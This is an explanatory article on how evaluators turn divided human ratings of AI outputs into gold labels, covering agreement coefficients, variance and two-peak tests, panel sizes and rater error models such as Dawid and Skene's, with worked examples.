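# When human raters split over AI outputs: what high variance means and how to treat the items

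## How human ratings become ground truth

Researchers and companies test AI systems partly by asking people to judge what the systems produce. A rater might read a chatbot's reply and score how helpful it is. Usually several people rate the same reply, and some rule combines their ratings into one. That rating then counts as the right answer, the "ground truth" used to score models. This works well when the raters mostly agree, but sometimes they split sharply. A split can mean that some raters made a mistake, that the question had more than one good answer, or that it left out a fact on which the answer depends.

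### Items, panels and gold labels

An item is what a rater judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI system's output together with the rating instructions and the options open to the rater. For a chatbot, the item normally has to include the user's prompt too, since a reply is hard to judge without it. In single-output grading, the rater judges one reply for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity, with a yes or no or on a scale, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some studies also ask how much better it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose one of five answers from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Most evaluations use forced choice, meaning the rater must pick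 one option even if several seem right.

A small group of people, called a panel, rates each item. MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, has four ratings per pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In HelpSteer2, a similar collection, three to five people rated each pair.

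Using such ratings as an answer key requires reducing them to one per item, called the gold label. A majority vote takes the option that most raters chose. A mean averages the scores, and a median takes the middle score when they are sorted. In adjudication, the raters discuss the item or a senior colleague decides. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which compares how well a language model and two human experts spot errors, uses a stricter rule. It counts an error as present only if both experts flagged it, so every item on which they disagreed was labeled "no error".

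The rule for turning ratings into a label can change the result a great deal. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "How much should I tip?" and it answers "15 to 20 percent". Ten people rate the reply from 1 to 5. Six imagine a restaurant in the United States and give it 5. Four imagine Japan, where tipping is not customary, and give it 1. The majority label and the median are both 5. The mean is (6 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 3.4, a middling score, although every rater gave the reply either the highest or the lowest score. If an adjudicator sets the label, it depends on which country the adjudicator has in mind.

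Suppose a reply to another question gets the ratings 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. Its mean is also 3.4, but nine of the ten ratings are within 0.6 points of it, while every rating of the tipping reply was at least 1.6 points away. A dataset that stores only means has the same entry for both replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) points out that HelpSteer2 was first released with only mean scores, and individual ratings were added in a later update.

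The tipping reply is a split item, meaning an item whose ratings diverge widely, whatever the cause. Its ratings are also two-peaked, meaning they cluster around two separate values with few (here none) between them. The country is an unstated condition, meaning a fact missing from the item that changes the right answer.

### Where gold labels are used

The simplest use of gold labels is to score models. A chatbot's test score may be the average of the gold labels for its replies. A model that does the raters' own job, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, gets a point each time its answer matches the gold label.

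Gold labels also go into training. A reward model learns from human ratings to give any reply a score, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score high. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is logistic(*r*A − *r*B), where *r*A and *r*B are the reward model's scores and the logistic function turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to prepare the ratings for this training. It gives a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one the same label. Practice varies, even within one study. *ResponseRank* uses the majority vote for its test labels but a single rating, drawn at random from the four, for each training label.

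The third use, testing LLM judges, has grown as human raters have become more expensive. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates the outputs of AI systems in place of people. To test one, evaluators have people rate a sample of items, make gold labels from those ratings, and count how often the judge matches them. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, is a recent example. Three people independently labelled 1,000 model responses, and the majority decision became the reference. The two LLM judges matched it on 90.8 and 91.5 percent of the responses they had validly judged. Those are good results, but a majority label doesn't show how large the majority was. On the tipping reply, an LLM judge that gives a 1 is marked wrong against the majority label, although four in ten people gave the same score.

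### Agreement coefficients

Before relying on gold labels, researchers usually check how far the raters agree. The raw percentage is a poor guide, because raters who guess will also agree now and then. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives a small example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

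| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater A chooses "statement" for 30 percent of the items and rater B for 40 percent. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348. The raters reached about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Computational linguists mostly look for values above 0.8.

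Kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree, because its correction for chance agreement lowers it most when one answer is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the human experts agreed on 92.6 percent of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.067. Nearly every label was "correct", so chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 92 percent.

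Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but works with any number of raters and can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where the researcher chooses how to weight each kind of disagreement, for example by the squared difference between two scores. This choice changes which of the two replies with a mean of 3.4 appears to have more agreement. Of the 45 pairs that ten raters form, 21 match exactly on the tipping reply and 16 on the other, so the tipping reply appears to have more agreement when only exact matches count. With squared differences, every mismatched pair on the tipping reply has a weight of 16, and no pair on the other reply has a weight above 4.

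All of this measures reliability, which is whether ratings are consistent. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the ratings capture what they should. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Ten raters who all live in Chicago, for example, would probably agree on a 5 for the tipping reply, even though the question doesn't mention a country.

An agreement coefficient also doesn't show how the raters did on a particular item. Kappa in the example above is calculated from four counts, so it would be 0.348 whichever 30 utterances the raters disagreed on. An overall coefficient can hide low agreement even on a large part of a dataset. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four raters who scored the coherence of a computer character's answers from 1 to 5, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on answers that addressed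 the question but 0.097, hardly better than chance, on evasive answers, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell evasive answers from direct ones, which was enough to raise the overall figure, but they could not reliably rank one evasive answer above another.

A low overall alpha can also make a panel look unable to grade when it agrees on most items. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Alpha was 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 on ten of the answers and −0.34 on the other five, which were all to one question. For that question, the official grading rules do not settle how to grade an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. The sample is tiny, but at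 any sample size, finding a split item requires looking at the ratings of that item.

### Noise or information

Researchers hold two views of what a split means. The older view is that each item has one true label and disagreement is noise. Good practice then means writing clearer instructions, training raters better, and using formulas to recover the true label from imperfect votes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces these formulas to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. Some defenders of this view would go further and score models only on items where raters largely agree.

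Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) reject that proposal in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They argue that many items have more than one correct answer, and that discarding the disagreement loses information and hides what the task is like. Plank (2022) makes a similar case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Her term covers plausible differences but not errors such as slips of attention, and she grants that a single truth makes sense for questions like whether an image contains a bird. Xu, Santosh and Plank have since argued that datasets of human preferences should preserve variation for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values, but this is a moral claim, and one can accept that splits carry information without accepting it.

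There is fairly strong evidence that splits are common and often meaningful. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, after excluding cases where raters had only slight preferences or none. They examined samples by hand and traced most of the divergence to causes such as reply length or prompts that left too much open, rather than to rater mistakes. Identifying the causes took judgment, and the researchers did not always agree.

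Still, people are less consistent than the information view might suggest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply only 68 percent of the time. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters contradict themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people explained their labels in writing and later reviewed their own and one another's explanations. Errors often turned up in what had looked like legitimate variation.

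So the noise view is right about a rater who meant to press 5 and pressed 1, because random slips tend to cancel out as a panel grows. It is wrong about the tipping reply, since a thousand raters with the same mix of assumptions would again divide six to four. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) puts both possibilities into one model. In its simple form, a rating reflects the item's true value plus error from the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies and the accidents of the moment. The fuller form also gives each rater a personal truth, equal to the shared value plus a stable difference in how that rater interprets the item. A single six-to-four vote fits many combinations of these terms, and its possible causes include the following.

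- A rater misreads the reply, presses the wrong key or gets tired, and would answer differently on another day.
- The question has a definite answer, but some raters do not know it or miss an error buried in a long or technical reply.
- Some raters are habitually stricter than others and use the lower end of the scale for replies that their colleagues would call average.
- The item leaves out a fact that changes the right answer, as with the country in the tipping question, and raters fill the gap differently (ambiguity).
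- Everyone understands the item in the same way, but the instructions do not say where to draw the line, as happened to the Thai examiners (vagueness).
- Raters want different things from a reply, such as brevity or detail, or hold different values about what is offensive or unsafe.
- Several options seem reasonable to the same rater, and the forced choice makes each person pick one more or less arbitrarily.

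## What variance and two-peaked ratings measure

Different causes of a split tend to produce different patterns in the ratings. One rater's mistake produces a single outlying score, while a missing fact can divide the panel into two groups. Whether an evaluator can tell these apart depends on the statistic and, even more, on the number of raters.

### Variance, entropy and the share outside the majority

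Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. On the tipping reply, six ratings lie 1.6 points above the mean of 3.4 and four lie 2.4 points below it, so the variance is (6 × 1.6² + 4 × 2.4²) / 10 = 3.84. The other reply with a mean of 3.4 has a variance of only 0.44. The maximum on a 1-to-5 scale is 4, when half the panel gives a 1 and the other half a 5. (Many programs divide by the number of ratings minus one, which gives 4.27 and 0.49 here. With three raters that choice raises the result by half, so it's worth stating.)

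A single outlying rating can produce a higher variance than an even split, so high variance doesn't necessarily mean that many raters disagree. Nine 5s and one 1 have a variance of 1.44, even though the 1 may be a misclick, while five 2s and five 4s have a variance of 1.

Variance also doesn't measure the shape of the distribution. If fifteen raters split into two camps, with five giving a 1 and ten giving a 4, their ratings have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Fifteen ratings spread evenly, three at each score from 1 to 5, have the same mean and variance.

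Entropy depends only on the share *p* of raters who chose each option, not on the distances between scores. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 for a unanimous panel, 1 when votes split evenly between two options, and 2.32 when they split evenly among five. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) defines an item's disagreement more simply, as the share of raters who did not choose the most common option.

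| Ratings | Variance | Entropy | Share outside the largest group | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping reply: four 1s, six 5s | 3.84 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Other reply: one 2, four 3s, five 4s | 0.44 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Five 1s, ten 4s | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Three each of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The second reply is more disputed than the tipping reply when measured by entropy or by the share of raters outside the largest group, as it was when only exact matches counted as agreement. These measures ignore the distance between ratings, which is reasonable for unordered labels but misleading on a scale. Entropy does separate the last two rows, which variance cannot. On a five-point scale, the easiest solution is to publish the five counts, since readers can calculate all the other figures from them.

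If a share *p* of the panel answers yes to a yes/no question, the variance of the ratings is *p*(1 − *p*), so it adds no information beyond *p*. Entropy and the minority's share rank yes/no items in the same order as variance does, so there is no need to choose between them. Asking whether yes/no ratings have two peaks makes no sense, because only two ratings are possible.

Even a well-measured variance combines several sources of variation. In Chew and colleagues' model, an item's difficulty affects every rater equally, so it changes the mean but not the variance. Stable differences between raters and one-off mistakes both add to the variance, and separating them requires raters to score many items, including some twice. An evaluator who knows what each rater assumed about an unstated condition can also split the variance by assumption, as a later section explains.

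### Tests for two peaks

Several statistics are meant to detect two peaks directly. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues wrote in *Good things peak in pairs* (2013) that it was unclear which one should be the gold standard. Most of the examples below come from biology and psychology, where samples are usually far larger than a rating panel.

The bimodality coefficient is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the ratings are. Kurtosis measures how much of their spread comes from a few values far from the mean. Two well-separated groups have low kurtosis, which raises the coefficient toward its maximum of 1. A flat distribution on a continuous scale scores 5/9, or about 0.556, and researchers usually treat a higher score as a sign of two peaks.

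This rule works badly on a five-point scale. All four sets of ratings in the table exceed 5/9, including the even spread, which scores 0.59, and the reply with nine of its ten ratings at 3 or 4. Any set with only two different values scores exactly 1, so nine 5s and one 4 would count as perfectly two-peaked.

*KitBase Expanded* (2026), a study of rice mutants, uses a common correction for small samples that replaces the kurtosis with (kurtosis − 3) + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)), where *n* is the number of values. This lowers the even spread to 0.40, as it should, but it also lowers the tipping reply to 0.47, so the clearest two-peaked item in the table no longer passes. Programs that also adjust the skewness and kurtosis for sample size would put the tipping reply back at 0.60, so with ten raters the result can depend on the software.

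Hartigan's dip test compares the cumulative curve of the data, which shows the share of values at or below each point, with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest gap between the two curves. The test's advantage is its p-value, the probability of a dip at least this large if the data came from a single-peaked distribution. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions and genome-wide evaluation* applied seven scores to 22,283 genes, and only the dip came with a p-value. With 200 values per gene, a dip above 0.037 was significant at the 5 percent level. Eight genes exceeded that cut-off, while 1,596 exceeded the recommended cut-off for another score.

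But the dip test assumes a continuous scale. On a five-point scale many raters give the same score, so the cumulative curve rises in steps, and the steps alone produce gaps. Suppose 200 raters score an output, and the scores 1 to 5 receive 20, 40, 80, 40 and 20 ratings. These ratings plainly have one peak, yet the dip is at least 0.1, far above the cut-off. The test suits a slider with a hundred positions much better. To use it on a coarse scale, an evaluator would need to simulate single-peaked ratings on that scale and derive a new cut-off from them.

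A mixture model treats the ratings as coming from one or more bell curves, each with its own center, width and weight. *KitBase Expanded* compares one curve with two using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. It takes a difference above 10 as strong evidence for two curves. Coarse scales can also mislead this method, because a curve can shrink onto one repeated score and fit it perfectly. Two curves don't always produce two peaks. If they have equal weight and width, they merge into one peak unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart.

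Mixture models also need a lot of data. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* found two peaks easy to identify in simulated samples of 3,000 values with well-separated means, and named limited sample size as a major obstacle. Different tests can also disagree. In *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades*, a study of the timing of eye movements, a comparison of one-peak and two-peak fits favored two peaks in 117 of 180 cases, while the bimodality coefficient was above its threshold in 45. For three to ten raters on a five-point scale, I expect a plain list of the ratings to be more useful than any of these tests.

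### How little a small panel shows

Most panels have three to five raters. If an item divides the population of raters exactly in half, three raters drawn at random will still all agree 25 percent of the time (2 × 0.5³), and five will all agree 6 percent of the time. If an item has one right answer and each rater chooses it 90 percent of the time, five raters will disagree 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵).

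A four-to-one vote is therefore almost useless for telling these two items apart, since the evenly divided item produces one 31 percent of the time and the easy item 33 percent. A three-to-two vote is better evidence, because the evenly divided item produces one 63 percent of the time and the easy item only 8 percent. But it hardly distinguishes an even division from a 70–30 one, which produces a three-to-two vote 44 percent of the time.

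What a dissenting vote indicates also depends on how common divided items are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items divide people evenly, and that 90 percent of people agree on each of the other 950. With five raters per item, about 47 of the divided items and 389 of the others will show some disagreement, so only about one in nine items with a dissenting vote is evenly divided. Requiring a larger minority helps, but mainly when the panel is larger too.

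| Raters | Smallest minority that counts as a split | Evenly divided items found | 90 percent items wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 94% | 41% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% | 8% |
| 10 | 3 | 89% | 7% |
| 20 | 6 | 96% | 1% |

Measuring the size of a split takes more raters than detecting one. With *n* raters, the margin of error for a share *p* is roughly 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A six-to-four vote among ten raters puts the yes share at 60 percent, give or take about 30 points. With a hundred raters, the margin is still about 10 points.

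Researchers who plan a panel often aim instead for a reliable average score. If two raters' scores for the same item correlate at ρ, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). *PainterBench* (2026), in which people rate drawings made by language models, used this formula to choose its panel size. It took a cautious estimate of ρ from a pilot on 30 drawings and solved for the *k* that would bring reliability to 0.75. That required 12 raters for creativity and 8 for recognizability, so the study used 12 for both. This is a sensible way to choose a panel when the average is what matters, which is not the case for the tipping reply.

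### Two studies with large panels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether raters still split when the panel is large. Their task was natural language inference, in which a rater assumes one sentence is true and judges whether a second is also true. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who answered on a slider from −50 (definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each rater's scores within a batch to the same mean and spread, which removes much of the effect of habitually strict or cautious raters.

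For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which they expected if there were one true answer plus noise. The other was a mixture that could use one or more curves. They then checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability. This guards against adding a second curve just to fit a few odd scores, since that would make the model worse at predicting new ratings.

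One curve was enough for most pairs. In 20 percent, the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and extra curves generally helped to predict the unseen ratings. More than two substantial curves were rare. One of the pairs with two clear peaks depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The 20 percent figure is good evidence that many splits are more than noise around one answer, though it is not an exact count of two-peaked items, because two curves can combine into a single peak.

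Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed only because they filled in missing context differently. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made a second version of each by swapping one word for a related one. Raters judged the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence against a full paragraph. Average variance rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture over the single curve was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

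Variance grew from sentences to paragraphs, but the evidence for separate groups did not change significantly. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who call the experiment exploratory, acknowledge that longer texts are harder to read and that tired or hurried raters would produce the same pattern. The experiment also tested surrounding text in general, such as a paragraph about boating on a canal, which may not contain the particular fact that raters were missing. The result therefore does not show that supplying that fact would fail.

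Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. They took about two thirds of the items from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing those on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The rest were the whole development set of αNLI, in which raters pick the more likely of two explanations for how one event led to another.

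With so many labels per item, careless mistakes could easily look like disagreement. Nie and colleagues therefore tested their raters on items where more than 95 percent of an earlier panel had agreed. Raters had to pass an entry test and a training round, and about a tenth of their later items were hidden checks. Average accuracy on the checks settled at around 92 percent, so careless mistakes alone would produce a minority of about seven or eight labels in a hundred.

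The new majority differed from the old one on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. These items had the closest votes in their datasets, and the changes affect only 4 and 5 percent of the full development sets. Two examples show how differently items with the same three-to-two vote can turn out with more raters. In one, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and raters judge whether the person is "falling to safety". In the other, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters judge whether she is listening to music. Both had originally received three votes for "definitely correct" and two for "neither". The hundred new raters split 50–50 on the first item, but 93 of them chose "neither" on the second, so its old gold label did not match what most people think.

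Even a hundred raters do not always give a stable majority label. Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each set to a second panel of a hundred raters. The two panels' majority labels matched on 97 percent of the αNLI items, 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items. The shares of raters choosing each label were much more stable. The two panels were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart on a measure of distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. On a closely divided item, a new panel can therefore split in nearly the same way, even though which label gets the majority is close to chance.

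Rater disagreement affects how to read model scores. The language models of the time matched the majority label on about 90 percent of the items with the most agreement and about half of those with the least. Harder items may explain some of that drop, but some must come from labels that another panel would have reversed.

### More items or more raters

A hundred raters per item is expensive, and a fixed budget forces a choice between many items with few ratings each and few items with many. In 2022 Plank called the right balance an open challenge. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied it by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to existing ratings and used it to generate new items, each with its own probabilities for the possible answers. They drew the simulated human ratings and model A's answers from those probabilities, and model B's answers from the same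 probabilities with some noise mixed in, so A was better by construction. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a significance test would detect that A was better.

The best design depended heavily on the metric used to score the models. One metric was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the panel's. Another was total variation, which compares the full spread of a model's answers with that of the panel's. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result within that budget.

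| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

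In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise evaluators who care about the majority vote to add items, and those who care about the range of opinion to add raters, often more than ten per item. They consider the usual one to five raters too few in many cases.

The direction of this advice is plausible, but its numbers may not suit real tests. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight items, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover one. That can work in the simulation because every item comes from the same distribution. A real chatbot test has to cover many kinds of request, which eight items can't do. The study's confidence intervals also suggest smaller panels. For total variation, they were narrowest with five to eight raters on four of the five datasets and with one rater on the fifth.

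Earlier, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated numerical ratings. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the panel's, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. When the score only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more. None of the paper's datasets had enough ratings per item to show how an item's ratings were distributed, so the simulation gave every item a single underlying bell curve and did not include two-peaked items like the tipping reply.

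In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies that collected one rating per document gave more stable rankings of the systems under test than studies that collected two ratings for half as many documents. The comparison stopped at two ratings per document, so it doesn't contradict results about panels of fifty or a hundred raters.

The simulations so far all treat each rating as independent. But one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater lowers the scores on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real ratings while tracking who gave them. In the toxic comments dataset, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference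 in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, tracking raters across items raised the best panel size for one measure of spread from 40 to 100.

The new method also weakens the rule that accuracy needs few raters. Accuracy did best with 40 raters per item on DICES, where *Forest vs Tree* had found one was best, and with 100 on D3code, where it had found two. On toxic comments, one rater was still best. The two studies add noise to model B in different ways, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the rule changes too much with the simulation to rely on without a pilot.

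These studies are about telling two models apart. To find split items instead, an evaluator can collect ratings in two stages. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary items, 50 of them evenly divided, the evaluator would first collect five ratings per item, then twenty new ones on each of the roughly 436 items with any dissent, for a total of about 13,700 ratings. Counting an item as split when at least six of the twenty new raters are in the minority would find about 45 of the 50. Starting with three ratings per item would cut the total to about 8,900 but find only about 36. Only the new ratings should count in the second stage, because the evaluator chose those items for their disagreement in the first.

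## Splits on questions that have a definite answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 2100 will be a leap year, and it replies, "Yes, because 2100 is divisible by four." Seven of ten raters mark the reply right, and three mark it wrong. The three are correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The item is determinate, meaning it has exactly one correct rating. The vote is similar to the six-to-four vote on the tipping reply, but the leap-year question includes every detail needed to answer it, so anyone can settle it by looking up the rule.

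Some raters make simple slips, some tend to approve any reply that sounds confident, and some don't know about the leap-year rule's exception for century years. Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that most people make.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers from the same patient. Their model assumes that each item has one true class, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer to items of each class. The method doesn't require knowing the true classes in advance. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate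 how likely each answer is to be correct for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two unnamed categories. In a chatbot version of it, the categories are "faulty" and "sound", and 20 percent of replies are faulty. Two raters mark a reply faulty and a third marks it sound. The table shows how likely each of these ratings is if the reply is faulty and if it is sound.

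| True class | Share of replies | Rater 1 says "faulty" | Rater 2 says "faulty" | Rater 3 says "sound" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00975 |
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the reply is sound is 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975) = 0.89, although two of the three raters called it faulty. This is partly because sound replies are more common to begin with. Even with equal numbers of faulty and sound replies, the probability would be 0.66, because the first two raters often flag sound replies and the third rarely misses a faulty one.

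The model has separate error rates for each class, so it can correct for a rater's tendency to favor one answer. If a rater says "faulty" 90 percent of the time regardless of the reply, those votes add no information and so don't affect the result. A rater who always gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question is as useful as one who is always right, as long as the other raters are accurate enough to reveal the pattern.

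The model's weak point is its assumption that raters err independently. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which raters marked names in text and tended to overlook the same difficult ones. The leap-year raters also share a mistake. If all ten are right 90 percent of the time on other items, each vote for a rating multiplies its odds by 9 and each vote against it divides them by 9. With four more votes for "right" than for "wrong", the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of "right", which is the incorrect rating. The same arithmetic gives the majority view of the tipping reply a 99 percent probability of being correct, even though that item has no single correct rating.

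So a high probability from this model is not evidence that a single answer exists. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to 45 English words in about 1,000 sentences each, with up to 25 online raters choosing the word's sense from the dictionary WordNet. For the noun "date", the model assigned one sense a probability of at least 0.99 in 97 percent of the sentences. Yet in 17 percent of cases, trained raters had picked one sense and the largest group of online raters had picked another. The next version of WordNet dropped the sense the trained raters had picked, so some of the apparent errors may have come from a distinction that the dictionary's editors did not keep.

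Later models relax the assumption that a rater is equally accurate on every item of a class. One such model, tested in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, subtracts an item's difficulty from each rater's ability. In the paper's comparison of six models on four datasets, the models with separate parameters for raters generally did best. An evaluator still can't use an item's difficulty to determine which answer is right when most of the panel has the same misconception.

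### Easy items, hard items and coin flips

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) attributes disagreement to hard items. In its model, all raters agree on easy items, but on hard ones each rater picks an answer by flipping their own coin, which may be biased. Raters sometimes agree on a hard item by chance, so it looks easy to an evaluator who sees only the ratings.

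If two raters choose between two possible labels for 1,000 items, they might agree on the 700 easy ones and each flip a fair coin on the 300 hard ones. Their coins will match about half the time, so they will also agree on about 150 hard items. Keeping only the agreed items leaves 850, of which 150, or 18 percent, have unreliable labels. If those 150 items have definite answers, about 75 of their labels will be wrong, even though the set is supposedly clean.

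Agreement coefficients would not reveal a problem. If the two answers are equally common, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, just above 0.67, which Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe as the usual threshold at the time. They show that under these conditions kappa estimates the share of easy items, here 70 percent. Adding raters and keeping only unanimous items helps a lot.

| Raters | Hard items with unanimous ratings | All unanimous items | Hard items among them |
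|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 850 | 18% |
| 3 | 75 | 775 | 10% |
| 5 | 19 | 719 | 3% |

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the number of hard items from the number of disagreements. If two raters label hard items by flipping fair coins and disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, the natural estimate is that the 900 agreed items include another 100 hard ones. Chance could make that number larger, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate an upper limit of 125 with 95 percent confidence. To be equally confident that at least 95 percent of the agreed items are easy, an evaluator could tolerate only 33 disagreements, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Five raters who agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items would meet the same standard with a kappa of only about 0.64, so a dataset with a mediocre kappa can still include a large set of reliable labels.

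These figures depend on the coins being fair. Suppose instead that a common misconception gives every rater a 90 percent chance of choosing the wrong answer on each hard item. Two raters would then agree on the wrong answer on 0.9² × 300 = 243 items, and five raters would on 177. Requiring unanimity removes guesses much more effectively than it removes shared mistakes.

### Evidence for a group of hard items

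Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, looked for hard items in an existing test of 800 pairs of short texts. Raters judged whether the first text implied the second. The researchers collected 20 answers per pair from a pool of 441 online workers, split each pair's answers at random into two sets of ten, and counted the yes answers in the first set.

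A mixture of three distributions, one for each type of pair, fitted the counts well and also matched the second set of answers. The best mixture of two, which we would expect to fit if every pair were either a clear yes or a clear no, fitted poorly.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Chance that a rater says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear no | 343 | 20% |
| Clear yes | 298 | 89% |
| Hard | 159 | 55% |

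Raters' answers were close to coin flips on about 20 percent of the pairs. A model with only 110 hard pairs still fitted acceptably, but one with 100 did not, so a cautious estimate is 14 percent. On the easy pairs, raters departed from the clear answer 11 to 20 percent of the time, more often than the 2009 model assumes.

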